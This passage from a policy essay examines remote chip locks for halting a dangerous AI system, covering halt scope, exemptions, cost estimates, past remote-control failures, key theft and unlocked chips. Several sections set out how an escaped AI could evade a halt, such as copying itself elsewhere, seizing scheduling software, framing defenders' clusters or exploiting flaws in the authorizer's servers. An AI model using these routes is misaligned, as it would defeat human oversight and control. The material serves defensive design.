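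Alternatively, each state could hold the key for the chips on its own territory. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft, and keys could be assigned by country in the same way. No foreign government could then switch off a country's chips. A worldwide halt would require every state to act separately, and any state that refused would become the obvious place for an escaped system to go.

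Key holders who can refuse licences can also keep chips off after the danger has passed. The holders could agree in advance that a halt ends after 72 hours unless they vote to extend it, and set their servers to resume signing licences automatically. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three holders would then have to break the agreement together to prolong a halt, and everyone could see which three had done it.

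## Choosing which chips to stop and limiting the damage

A halt that stops more chips is more likely to include the ones running the dangerous system, but it also stops more work that people depend on. The authorizer could choose any scope from a single job to every locked chip in the world. The right choice depends mostly on how much the authorizer knows about where the system is running.

### From one job to every chip

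| Scope | What the authorizer needs to know | What else stops | How a dangerous system could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job | Which job is dangerous, and how a chip can recognise it | Nothing | It starts again under another name |
| One chip | The chip's identity | Any other job that needs the chip | It moves to a spare chip |
| One cluster | Where the system is running | All other work in the cluster | It copied itself out beforehand |
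| One customer | Which account the system uses, and which chips that account is renting | The customer's other work, at every site | It has a second account |
| One chip model | What hardware the system runs on | All other work on that model, worldwide | It moves to another model with enough memory |
| One country | Which chips are in the country | AI services hosted there, including those for users abroad | It has a copy abroad |
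| Every locked chip | Only that the emergency is real | Every AI service that runs on locked chips | It runs on chips without locks |

The authorizer needs the most information for the scopes in the middle of the table. Stopping one customer requires an up-to-date list of the chips they rent, which only the cloud company has, while stopping a chip model requires only the model's name. A broad halt lets the authorizer act without knowing where the system is, but it also cuts off everyone else who uses the same chips.

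Stopping any one of the chips running a copy of a model can interrupt the whole copy. For example, a trillion-parameter model spread over seven chips can't work with six. The interruption may be short, because cluster management software often moves a failed job to spare hardware.

Expiring licences are a poor way to stop one customer in a shared data centre. With 12-hour licences, the cloud company might already have rented the chip to someone else by the time the chip stopped. The authorizer would need a signed refusal that takes effect quickly, or it could just ask the cloud company to close the customer's account.

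A halt limited to one country would affect people elsewhere, because data centres serve users abroad. Lawfare points out that even a European-owned service may run on American chips and software, so an American authorizer could also stop services that no American company owns.

### Matching the halt to the incident

Feldgoise and colleagues explain in their November guidance for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that kill switches at every level can be narrow or broad. At the network level, an operator can block one address or cut the connections between many. At the hardware level, it can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader measures tend to cause more collateral damage.

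The right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block the criminal's address or restrict access to the model. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, officials may need several broader measures at once, and more coordination between the people who control them. The guidance suggests that officials find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive measure or combination that will stop it, and work out who controls each measure and how to contact them. Those people may work for neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

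By this standard, a chip halt will often be the wrong choice, because closing an account or shutting down a model does less damage. Colgan and colleagues arrange the options as a ladder with six rungs:

1. Monitoring the system
2. Revoking its credentials or disconnecting it voluntarily
3. Shutting down the model
4. Shutting down the facility
5. Forcing network companies to disconnect it
6. Cutting grid power, which they call the least precise and costliest option

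Where a chip lock ranks among these options depends on how many chips it stops. Locking one cluster is about as precise as shutting down the facility and doesn't need the operator's help. Locking every chip would do far more damage than cutting power to one site.

Officials may also need to act in two places at once. Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop* that an agent's model and the program that carries out its instructions usually run on servers belonging to different companies. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that provides for halting an agent at several sites at once.

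Choosing the least disruptive measure is risky if the AI system can react. Stopping one cluster would warn any copies elsewhere that people were looking for them, and a 500 GB model can copy itself in less than seven minutes over a fast connection. If officials widened the halt gradually, the system might keep spreading to chips they hadn't yet stopped. Gruetzemacher argues that containment has to end a system's freedom to operate both locally and globally, although the system may survive in a contained state. If a system may already have spread, it would be better to stop every chip it could plausibly have reached, then release chips as people clear them. If the problem is only that a company refuses to shut down its model, the authorizer can start with that company's clusters.

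An order can also have a much broader effect than its author intended. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, for example, cut off American users too. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the suspension at 19 days. Forrester judged in *Total Recall* that it probably did little harm to businesses, because the models were so new that few had built anything on them. It still had unexpected effects. The British politician Al Carns, quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model.

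When an order to halt chips targets one country or customer, operators will probably stop too many if they can't tell which chips it covers and face heavy fines for disobeying it.

### Ways to make a halt more precise

In the main version of Petrie's 2025 design, the authorizer can't be sure which chip sent a request, because the circuits hold no secret that could identify the chip. If the authorizer refused licences to one cluster, whoever controlled it could pass its requests through another data centre still receiving licences. The authorizer could give each site only enough licences for its own chips, but a site with idle chips would have spare licences.

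The separate batch keys that Petrie suggests to protect against theft would prevent this, and would let the authorizer stop one batch of chips without stopping the others. A chip that checks for one key can't use a licence signed with another, whoever passes it on. The batches would have to be large, because each new hardwired key would probably require changing the pattern the factory uses to print the chips. It seems practical to have a separate key for each chip model, but not for each customer. Petrie also sketches circuits that each store their own secret, which would let the authorizer license chips individually but would give attackers a secret to extract.

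A licence could also specify the work a chip may do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside the AI chip that compares the contents of the chip's memory with the job the owner has declared. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. An authorizer could use the processor to halt everything except an approved list of jobs, such as a hospital's model for reading X-rays. This would work well for specialised models but badly for general ones, because the same model can help a student with homework or break into a company, and approving it would also approve whatever its agents do.

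Slowing chips rather than stopping them would give operators more say over which work continues. If a lock cut every chip in a data centre to a tenth of its speed, the operator could give the remaining capacity to hospitals and drop less urgent work. But an AI system that had taken over the scheduling software could keep that capacity for itself. If it had been using 5% of the data centre's capacity, the remaining 10% would be twice what it needed.

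Limits on communication between chips can restrict some uses without preventing others. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists these limits, along with chip kill switches, as controls that governments could apply at data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The group could still answer questions, because sending text requires little data, but it couldn't exchange enough data with chips outside the group to take part efficiently in a large training run.

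Such a limit would also slow down copying of the model. At one megabit per second, a 500 GB model would take 46 days to leave the group. But about 20,000 words could still leave every second, and an agent that is breaking into other companies' systems can do much of its work by sending text, so the limit might hardly affect it.

None of these tools is ready for an outside authority to use. Separate batch keys and approved workloads are still only proposals, although the WADJET experiments on an FPGA are a step towards approving individual jobs. Slowing exists in a weak form, since Nvidia's software slows unlicensed virtual machines and owners can slow their own chips. Communication limits are probably the closest to use, because Scher and Thiergart think they would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would still need physical access to the data centre.

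### Exemptions for hospitals and emergency services

Politicians would almost certainly want to exempt hospitals and emergency services, but every exemption leaves chips running that a dangerous system could take over. Exempting one in a thousand of the 5 million accelerators in the earlier example would leave enough to run about 710 copies of a trillion-parameter model. The system may also already be inside hospitals' networks, as in the example from Colgan and colleagues.

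Even deciding which chips to exempt would be difficult. Many hospitals presumably use AI through a cloud company, so their work runs in the same data centres, and sometimes on the same chips, as other customers' work. Exempting only hospital-owned chips would leave out most of the chips these hospitals use, while exempting whole data centres would defeat the purpose of the halt.

A delay would be safer than a full exemption. Chips that serve hospitals could keep a 12-hour reserve while others stopped immediately, which would give staff time to switch to procedures that don't need AI. The operator could disconnect these chips from the public internet in the meantime. The delay only works if the hospital has such procedures and has practised them. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations in general to plan for a shutdown.

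*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that switching AI off could create an even greater hazard if the AI supports essential services. Lawmakers have mostly ignored this problem. Perez found only two proposals that consider the harm a stop could cause. One of them, California's S.B. 1047, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

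### What would stop working

A halt limited to data-centre accelerators would leave most other GPUs running. Nvidia cites CT scanners, self-driving cars and game consoles in its case against kill switches, but these generally contain different products and do their main work locally. A scanner would still produce images, although a hospital that sent them to a cloud model for a second opinion would lose that service. A law that defined the covered chips badly could include every GPU.

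If a halt exempts other GPUs, people could still use them to run large models. Sixteen gaming cards with 32 GB of memory each would have just enough memory to hold a 500 GB model, though slow links between the cards would make it run badly. A halt would also stop work on data-centre accelerators that has nothing to do with chatbots or agents, such as weather forecasting and scientific simulation.

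Most people would notice the loss of chatbots first. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In August, OpenAI said its models reached more than two million businesses, according to CTV News.

It is less clear how many businesses depend on AI. In the Census Bureau's survey for late September and early October, 24.6% of American businesses used AI, as did 27.6% of those in health care and social assistance (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the recent average was 40.7% (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September. That figure seems too high for the whole economy, because it comes from a narrower group than the Census Bureau surveys,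 businesses whose transactions the payment company Ramp can see (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

These surveys count a clinic that drafts letters with AI the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. That suggests many firms could manage without AI for a few days, although they may rely on it more now than when the survey came out in February.

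### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was still widespread, because many of the companies that used CrowdStrike ran critical services. The share of AI chips that an emergency stop disables may also be a poor guide to how much harm it does.

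The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest American companies $5.4 billion (Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). About a quarter of them were disrupted, losing an average of $43.6 million each. Airlines lost an average of $143 million and manufacturers $6 million (Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion*, 2024). Health care had the largest total loss, at $1.94 billion (Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*). Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses, so a law allowing chip halts might need to provide compensation.

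*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports scans of hospitals' internet services before, during and after the outage. The scans detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly relevant to patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48. The study didn't measure whether any patients were harmed.

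A chip halt would be milder in some ways than the outage caused by CrowdStrike's update. Ordinary computers would keep working, and the authorizer could restart chips by sending licences, whereas technicians needed direct access to each computer that the update had crashed.

The outage also shows a risk of installing locks at all. CrowdStrike's software was meant to protect computers, but it had enough control over them that one bad update crashed millions at once. A bad update to a chip lock could halt chips worldwide without anyone having ordered it. Manufacturers could reduce the risk by updating a few chips at a time.

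### A rough estimate of the cost

Suppose the authorizer stops every data-centre accelerator in the world for 72 hours. The lost output depends on three assumptions:

- The world produces about $120 trillion of goods and services a year, or $986 billion in three days.
- AI contributes 1.4% of this. That is the average productivity gain that the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected over the next three years, so it is probably too high for the present, especially outside rich countries.
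- Losing AI suddenly costs three times its normal contribution, because people who have reorganised their work around it can't return to their old methods overnight. This is a guess.

The cost is then $986 billion × 0.014 × 3, or about $41 billion. If the sudden loss cost only as much as AI's normal contribution, the total would be $14 billion, and if it cost ten times as much, $138 billion. The idle chips themselves would cost much less, about $1.1 billion for 5 million chips over three days at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour.

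Judging by the CrowdStrike figures, $41 billion is at least plausible. If each of the 500 largest American companies had lost the average $43.6 million, the total would have been about $22 billion. The estimate leaves out deaths, falls in share prices and the cost of a restart that goes wrong.

### False alarms and halts withheld

A false alarm would waste the full cost of the halt, while withholding a necessary halt would cost whatever harm it could have prevented. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the harm it would cause, r the share of that harm the halt would prevent, and C the cost of the halt. The halt is worth ordering if:

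p × r × L > C

The table assumes that a halt would prevent half the harm. The cost of halting one cluster covers only the rent of its chips.

| Halt | Cost | Harm if the danger is real | Probability of danger that justifies the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 100,000 chips for a day | $7 million | $100 million | 14% |
| Every accelerator for 72 hours | $41 billion | $100 billion | 82% |
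| Every accelerator for 72 hours | $41 billion | $10 trillion | 0.8% |

A worldwide halt is therefore hard to justify for anything short of a catastrophe, but a 1% chance of a large enough catastrophe would justify one. A reasonable suspicion would often be enough to justify halting a single cluster.

The quorum also affects these costs. Under the 3-of-5 scheme and error rates in the earlier example, one false alarm in 860 leads to a halt, so each false alarm would cost about $48 million on average. The same scheme misses about 6% of real emergencies. If each emergency would cause $10 trillion of harm and a halt would prevent half of it, those misses would cost an average of $300 billion per emergency. Missed emergencies would therefore cost more in total than mistaken halts unless there were more than about 6,000 false alarms for every real emergency.

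People may well make that mistake anyway. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives don't favour using a kill switch, even when it is trivial to build, because a shutdown hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations. Perez used two language models to classify reports of harm from AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents.

Perez also describes a case in which stopping a machine would have done almost no harm. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed without pressing the marked stop button, and the man later died. An official deciding whether to halt chips would have far less certain evidence and far more to lose from being wrong. Agreeing in advance how much evidence justifies stopping a cluster, and how much justifies stopping every chip, would make that decision easier.

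## Protecting the shutdown feature from attackers

An attacker could use a remote shutdown feature to stop chips that should be running (a wrongful halt), or could keep chips running after the authorizer has tried to stop them (an evaded halt). Nvidia and other critics, who argue that any such feature would become a target, are mostly concerned about wrongful halts. Designers of chip locks have worried more about evaded halts. The primary goal in Petrie's 2025 paper, for example, is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. Petrie adds that attackers must not be able to turn the lock against lawful owners, extract data through it or corrupt the chip's calculations.

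A shutdown feature would attract attackers, as critics say. Past cases include attackers who wanted to trigger a shutdown and attackers who wanted to prevent one, and a defence against one kind often helps the other kind.

### What happened to earlier remote controls

The closest precedent for a wrongful halt involved satellite modems. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers broke into the management network of the KA-SAT satellite internet service. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that they sent legitimate management commands to a large number of home modems at once, which overwrote data the modems needed to get online. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe lost their connection, including most of the active ones in Ukraine.

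Viasat found no permanent damage to the modems, which a factory reset could restore. Sending customers replacements was often quicker, and the company had shipped nearly 30,000 by 30 March. Halted chips would be easier to restart because they would only need new licences, provided the authorizer could still issue them.

The modems carried out commands sent through their management network. A chip that checks signatures could have the same problem, because a valid signature proves only that somebody used the right key. An attacker who controlled the authorizer's computers could use its signing equipment to sign refusals it never approved. The authorizer could limit the damage by capping the share of chips that signed refusals can stop in an hour, but with a cap of 1%, a real worldwide halt would take 100 hours.

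The Clipper chip had the opposite problem, because its users could block the government's access. The US government proposed the chip in April 1993 to encrypt communications on telephones and other devices while still giving officials access. The chip attached a copy of each call's key to the call, and officials could unlock the copy with secrets split between two agencies. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls finding in 1994 that a user could make this copy useless to officials and keep the strong encryption. He was then a researcher at AT&T, the only company that made a full product with the chip.

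The federal standards institute, NIST, replied for the government on 2 June 1994 in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. NIST stressed that the flaw affected only official access, not users' privacy. Government researchers had known that a determined user could defeat the access feature, and had accepted this. NIST added that the method was too slow for ordinary phone calls, and that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would probably use a different device. NIST didn't announce a repair in the statement.

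Nvidia cites Clipper as a warning against built-in controls. The flaw Blaze found in 1994 shows that users may escape such a control, but it didn't let outsiders listen to calls. Blaze also objected that the government's growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target, which better supports Nvidia's point. He thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, partly because it required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. The government gave up on the idea by the end of the 1990s.

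In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia. The group threatened to publish it unless Nvidia removed the limits on cryptocurrency mining from its RTX 30 graphics cards, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*. This supports the claim that usage locks become targets. The attackers wanted the cards to do more, so a lock on AI chips might attract similar attacks from owners who want to evade a halt.

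### Defences that help the other attacker

Several measures that make one failure less likely make the other more likely:

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Longer licences | Stopping chips by cutting off the licence service | Using chips after a halt |
| More backup copies of the signing key | Disabling chips by destroying the key | Stealing the key |
| Cancelling a chip's allowance when it detects an attack | Tricking the licence check | Stopping chips by setting off the detector |
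| Destroying a chip if someone opens it | Removing the lock | Sabotaging chips on site |
| Letting unlicensed chips do small jobs | Shutting owners out completely | Running an escaped model on a few chips |
| Requiring regular firmware updates | Exploiting an old flaw | Stopping chips with a bad or missing update |

Petrie suggested the attack detector, which would set the allowance to zero when it detected a sudden disturbance, such as a change in voltage, that an attacker might use to make the licence check malfunction. A faulty power supply might also trigger it, as might an attacker who had taken over the data centre's power controls and only wanted the chips to stop.

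*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small processor that enforces agreed rules. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the chip's secrets and could also permanently disable the chip. This tamper response would be kept separate from the rule-enforcing processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A saboteur inside the building could still trigger it, but they could also physically destroy the chip without it.

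They also describe a "baseline ruleset" that would let chips do some work even without a licence. One version would always allow clusters too small to do anything highly dangerous. For an emergency halt, that size limit would have to be very low, because seven 80 GB chips can run a trillion-parameter model. Another version would always allow certain approved models, but nobody could withdraw approval from a model that later proved dangerous. Petrie and colleagues warn that bugs in the baseline would also be hard to fix, because the rules apply even if owners do nothing, which makes it difficult to force owners to update them.

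In the same design, the processor could block the chip unless its owner installed an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. The people in charge could shorten the interval in an emergency to fix flaws quickly, but anyone who gained control of the setting could shorten it to an hour, withhold the next update and halt every chip.

### Stolen keys

An attacker who steals a licensing key can keep chips running through a halt, and one who steals a key for shutdown commands can stop them. The usual defences are to keep the key in secure hardware, require a quorum to use it, and use different keys for different batches of chips. None of these helps much once an attacker has a working key, because the chips will accept anything signed with it until somebody notices the theft and makes the chips reject the key.

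The Lapsus$ theft shows how long that can take. The leaked data included two certificates that Nvidia had used to show that Windows drivers and programs came from the company. One had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals used them to make malware look genuine. The group had published only 20 GB of the 1 TB it claimed to have.

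After attackers used leaked Nvidia certificates to sign malware, a security consultant expected Microsoft to block the certificates soon (ITPro, *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, 2022). The security company Sophos later described a leaked Nvidia certificate as revoked (*Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain*). Sophos also explained that Microsoft revokes a certificate only after somebody notices and reports malware signed with it.

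The stolen certificates were for Windows software, and the theft didn't give anyone control of Nvidia's GPUs. But it shows that a chip lock needs a way to make old keys stop working, which would be difficult in Petrie's 2025 design because the public number is hardwired. The H100's start-up security lets Nvidia revoke firmware keys, and a chip lock could have a similar feature. However, an attacker who could revoke the authorizer's only key would have another way to stop every chip.

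Lapsus$ announced its theft because it wanted to extort its victim. A spy agency would keep quiet, and a stolen key may leave no trace if nobody has used it. The authorizer should therefore plan to replace keys on a schedule, even when it has no reason to suspect a theft.

### Destroyed keys

If an attacker destroyed every copy of a hardwired licensing key, the chips that depended on it would stop working permanently once their allowance ran out. At the rent assumed earlier, $3 per chip per hour, 5 million chips provide computing worth $131 billion a year. Petrie's encrypted backups are the main defence, but each backup gives attackers another copy of the key to steal.

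Suppose that in any year each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of theft and a 1 in 100 chance of destruction, and that these events are independent. The numbers are only for illustration.

| Copies of the key | Chance that a thief gets at least one | Chance of losing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | about 1 in 330 | 1 in 1 million |
| 5 | about 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 billion |

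Two copies would be best if theft and destruction were equally bad, and three if destruction were 100 times as bad. Beyond that, each extra copy would mostly increase the risk of theft. Encrypting the backups changes the numbers, but people must then protect the decryption key from both theft and loss. The real chance of losing all the copies together is much higher than the table shows, because an attacker trying to destroy them would look for every one.

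The authorizer could also sign, in advance, a message that permanently unlocks the chips, and store it for use only if the key were gone. This would prevent the worst outcome of a wrongful halt, but the message would be an ideal target for thieves who want to evade a halt.

A firmware lock is easier to repair because the manufacturer could sign new firmware containing a new authorizer's public key, and owners could install it. But anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing key could replace the authorizer in the same way, which could defeat the lock.

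Petrie suggests adding some circuits that don't use public numbers, in case somebody builds a quantum computer that can forge signatures. Each would share a 256-bit secret with the authorizer, which would need a database of all these secrets, much like the one Blaze worried about. With 1,000 such circuits on each of a million chips, the database would take up 32 GB and fit on a memory stick. Anyone who copied it could satisfy those circuits indefinitely, and anyone who destroyed every copy would disable the chips.

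If a chip mixes several kinds of circuit, an attacker who wants to use it without permission would have to defeat most of the circuits, whatever their kind. But a saboteur might have to disable only one kind, because the chip needs all of them to calculate correctly.

### Cutting off the licence service

An attacker could prevent licences from reaching the chips without compromising the keys. Longer-lasting licences and a backup satellite link would help, but the attacker could also target the satellite link, as attackers did when they cut off Viasat's satellite internet customers. Delivering licences by hand on storage devices should still work, as long as the authorizer can sign them and someone can travel to the chips.

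An attacker could also block the service by flooding it with false requests. Requests in Petrie's main design don't identify the chip, so the authorizer can't tell real requests from fake ones. Because each request is only 128 bits long, an attacker with a connection of about 30 megabits per second, which many homes have, could send ten times the 23,000 requests a second that the service in the earlier example would normally handle.

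The obvious way to stop attackers from blocking everyone's licences is to accept requests only from registered data centres and to limit how many each can send. An attacker who broke into one data centre could then block only that site's licences. The register would also need protection, because deleting a data centre from it would have the same effect as a halt.

Location checks could cause a wrongful halt in a similar way. If a chip works only after a trusted server confirms where it is, the server's operator can disable the chip by not replying. Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding the chip's identity from the server, so the operator can't single it out, and letting chips use servers run by several countries. They point out that an operator could defeat the first measure by ignoring all anonymous requests. Accepting more countries' servers would make a wrongful halt harder, but a single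 dishonest country could then falsely confirm the locations of smuggled chips.

### Flaws inserted during design or manufacture

Someone who helps design or make a chip could add a hidden way to bypass or trigger the lock. Petrie proposes that auditors check the final design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and photograph their circuits.

Sampling is much better at detecting chips altered to evade a halt than chips altered to cause a wrongful one. An evader who wants a large amount of computing power needs thousands of altered chips. If 10,000 of 5 million chips were altered, a random sample of 3,000 would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one. A saboteur who wanted to disrupt a single company's training runs might need to alter only 100, since one failed chip can interrupt a whole run. The same sample would then have about a 6% chance of including an altered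 chip, and examining the sample would destroy about 3,000 good chips.

If the flaw is in the design itself, every chip will match the drawings, so inspecting a sample won't reveal it. Auditors will find it only if they understand the design well enough to notice. Petrie and colleagues therefore want their enclosure and its processor to be fully open to inspection, so that rival states can each check for anything the other has hidden there. Attackers could study the published design too. That risk seems acceptable for a small circuit that many people check, but less so for a large existing chip whose flaws nobody has yet had to look for.

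Accidental flaws are probably more common than deliberate ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that leading AI chips lack a region used only for security. Nvidia's GPUs have a processor with broader duties, which is harder to secure. Several security experts interviewed for the study thought a dedicated region would help, though one said that researchers had broken every such region they obtained. Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to tolerate weaknesses, because improving a security feature can delay the whole chip.

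### The 2025 findings on protected processing

Many server processors and AI chips have a protected mode called confidential computing, which encrypts data while the hardware is using it, so even someone who controls the server can't read it. In a process called attestation, the hardware can also sign a report of what software it is running. An authorizer could use these reports to check that a chip has the latest firmware, has used up its old licences or has stopped working. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions of their system to build on these features.

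In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech published an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted secret keys from the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. They could also use stolen attestation keys to undermine Nvidia's protected mode, making work appear protected when it wasn't. The attack requires equipment costing less than $1,000 and physical access to the server.

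Intel and AMD both replied that their products aren't meant to resist people with physical access, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the company doesn't plan to mitigate this attack. However, in December 2025 AMD did release mitigations for another attack that requires physical access, which its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers.

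Companies did repair a flaw that needed no physical access. Researchers at Google found that several generations of AMD server processors didn't properly check the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. AMD warned in February 2025 that someone with administrator access to a server could load malicious microcode and remove the protection from customers' data.

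In their demonstration, the Google researchers made the processor's random-number instruction return 4. A chip lock that drew its nonces from an instruction compromised this way would use the same nonce every time, so one licence would work forever. Petrie's circuits would each generate their own random numbers, and could combine several sources so that corrupting one wouldn't be enough.

According to the disclosure on the security mailing list oss-sec (2025), Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD fixed it 83 days later, on 17 December, and the public learned of it on 3 February 2025. Computer makers still had to pass the fix on to their customers, and for some of AMD's newest server processors, the update wasn't due until April. An AI system that found a similar flaw in a chip lock could have months to use it, even if the defenders found it on the same day.

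These findings mainly make it easier to evade a halt. An owner with a stolen attestation key could send the authorizer false reports that its chips had stopped. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have the same dependence, since a customer checks a report from the server's processor together with one from the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The main circuit in Petrie's 2025 design avoids this problem only because it can't sign reports at all.

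### If the attacker is the AI system

An escaped AI system might benefit from both failures at once, with its own chips still running while the chips that defenders were using to search for it stopped. It might be able to stop the defenders' chips without attacking the shutdown feature. If it made their cluster look like the source of the problem, the authorizer might halt that cluster by mistake.

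Physical attacks such as TEE.fail are a smaller worry here than software flaws, because the AI system would have to persuade or pay a person to carry them out. In a July working draft on AI and security policy, ekr (2026) concludes that AI models are very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that attackers currently have the advantage. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS report, suggests one reason. If the best AI models are expensive to run, defenders may not be able to afford to check everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate on one part.

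That argument is less worrying for the lock itself. Each of Petrie's circuits would have about 40,000 transistors, which is small enough for defenders to examine very thoroughly. They could not examine everything around the lock as thoroughly, including the authorizer's office network, suppliers and employees' laptops, so an AI system would probably attack those first.

With the kind of administrator access that agents gained at Hugging Face, an AI system inside the authorizer's servers could make the secure hardware keep signing licences without stealing the signing key. Disconnecting the signing equipment from every network would be safest, but the equipment couldn't then answer thousands of requests a second. A reasonable compromise is a connection so simple that it can carry only nonces in one direction and licences in the other, with a physical switch that lets someone on site cut it.

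The people building the system will probably want AI to help write its software. Petrie and colleagues imagine AI programmers developing the rules for their enclosure, with at least as much computing power going to other AI systems that check the work. This could be a good way to find flaws, but the authorizer might later need to use the emergency stop on copies of the same models. I'd want the reviewers to include models from other developers, and people to check the licence circuit by hand.

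### If the attacker is a state at war

A state can attack the shutdown feature in ways that an escaped AI system can't easily match, because it has physical access to the chips on its territory, may have helped to make them, and may know secret weaknesses in encryption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes firmware licences on current chips as "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". Cameras and tamper-evident seals might help, but inspectors need access to maintain them, and a state at war would probably expel the inspectors. The shutdown feature would then at best delay the state while it worked out how to remove the feature.

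A state might also want to shut down an enemy's chips. The 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network is a realistic model. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), cites reports that US officials blamed the Russian military. A state could prepare a similar attack on a licence service years in advance and save it for the first day of a war.

An enemy could trigger a shutdown by using missiles to destroy the sites that sign the chips' licences. If each licence needed signatures from three of five sites, destroying three would stop all chips with 12-hour licences within half a day. Hidden backup sites would reduce the risk if the authorizer could start them within those 12 hours.

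Governments will consider this risk before they agree to install locks. Armed forces would probably demand unlocked chips for their own use, or licences that last for months. Both options would protect them against a wrongful halt in a war, but would also leave computing power that an escaped AI system could use. The coded locks on nuclear weapons involve the same trade-off, and on later versions an attempt to bypass the lock leaves the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilds it. That is sensible for a weapon in storage, but a country whose hospitals and banks depend on AI chips would find it much harder to accept chips that respond the same way.

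### What chips already expose, and what a halt would add

Part of the danger that critics describe exists already. AI chips accept firmware signed by their manufacturer, so someone who stole Nvidia's firmware key could, in principle, write an update that disables an H100. The AMD flaw shows that a weakness in signature checking can affect millions of customers even when no one has built a kill switch. Critics who think no organisation can safely hold a key that controls so many chips should also worry about the keys that manufacturers hold now.

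Still, a halt feature would add several new risks. A chip now keeps working if its manufacturer goes out of business or loses its firmware key, but a chip with an expiring licence would stop when the licence ran out. A failure that today would only hinder future updates could disable every chip within days.

The new key would also be more exposed than the manufacturer's firmware key. A manufacturer needs its firmware key only when it releases an update, and can keep it offline the rest of the time. An authorizer's equipment would have to stay online to sign licences at all hours, in response to requests from all over the world. Shutdown commands would avoid this exposure, since the authorizer would rarely need to sign one, but a thief could then use the key to stop chips directly.

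The biggest change is that owners could not refuse a shutdown command. Today, a data centre that receives a firmware update can wait a week, try it on a few machines and reject it if those machines fail, so a malicious update would reach cautious owners slowly, if at all. No engineering can preserve that protection in full, because an emergency stop has to work even when an owner won't cooperate or has lost control.

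## Dealing with chips that have no lock

No AI chip in use in December 2026 has a lock that an outside authority could use to stop it. If manufacturers began fitting locks, the old chips would keep working for years, and an escaped AI system could move to those. The number of chips without locks still in use would depend on how fast the world buys chips, how long owners keep them and which manufacturers fit the locks.

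### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates computing power from chip sales and counts it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.5. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

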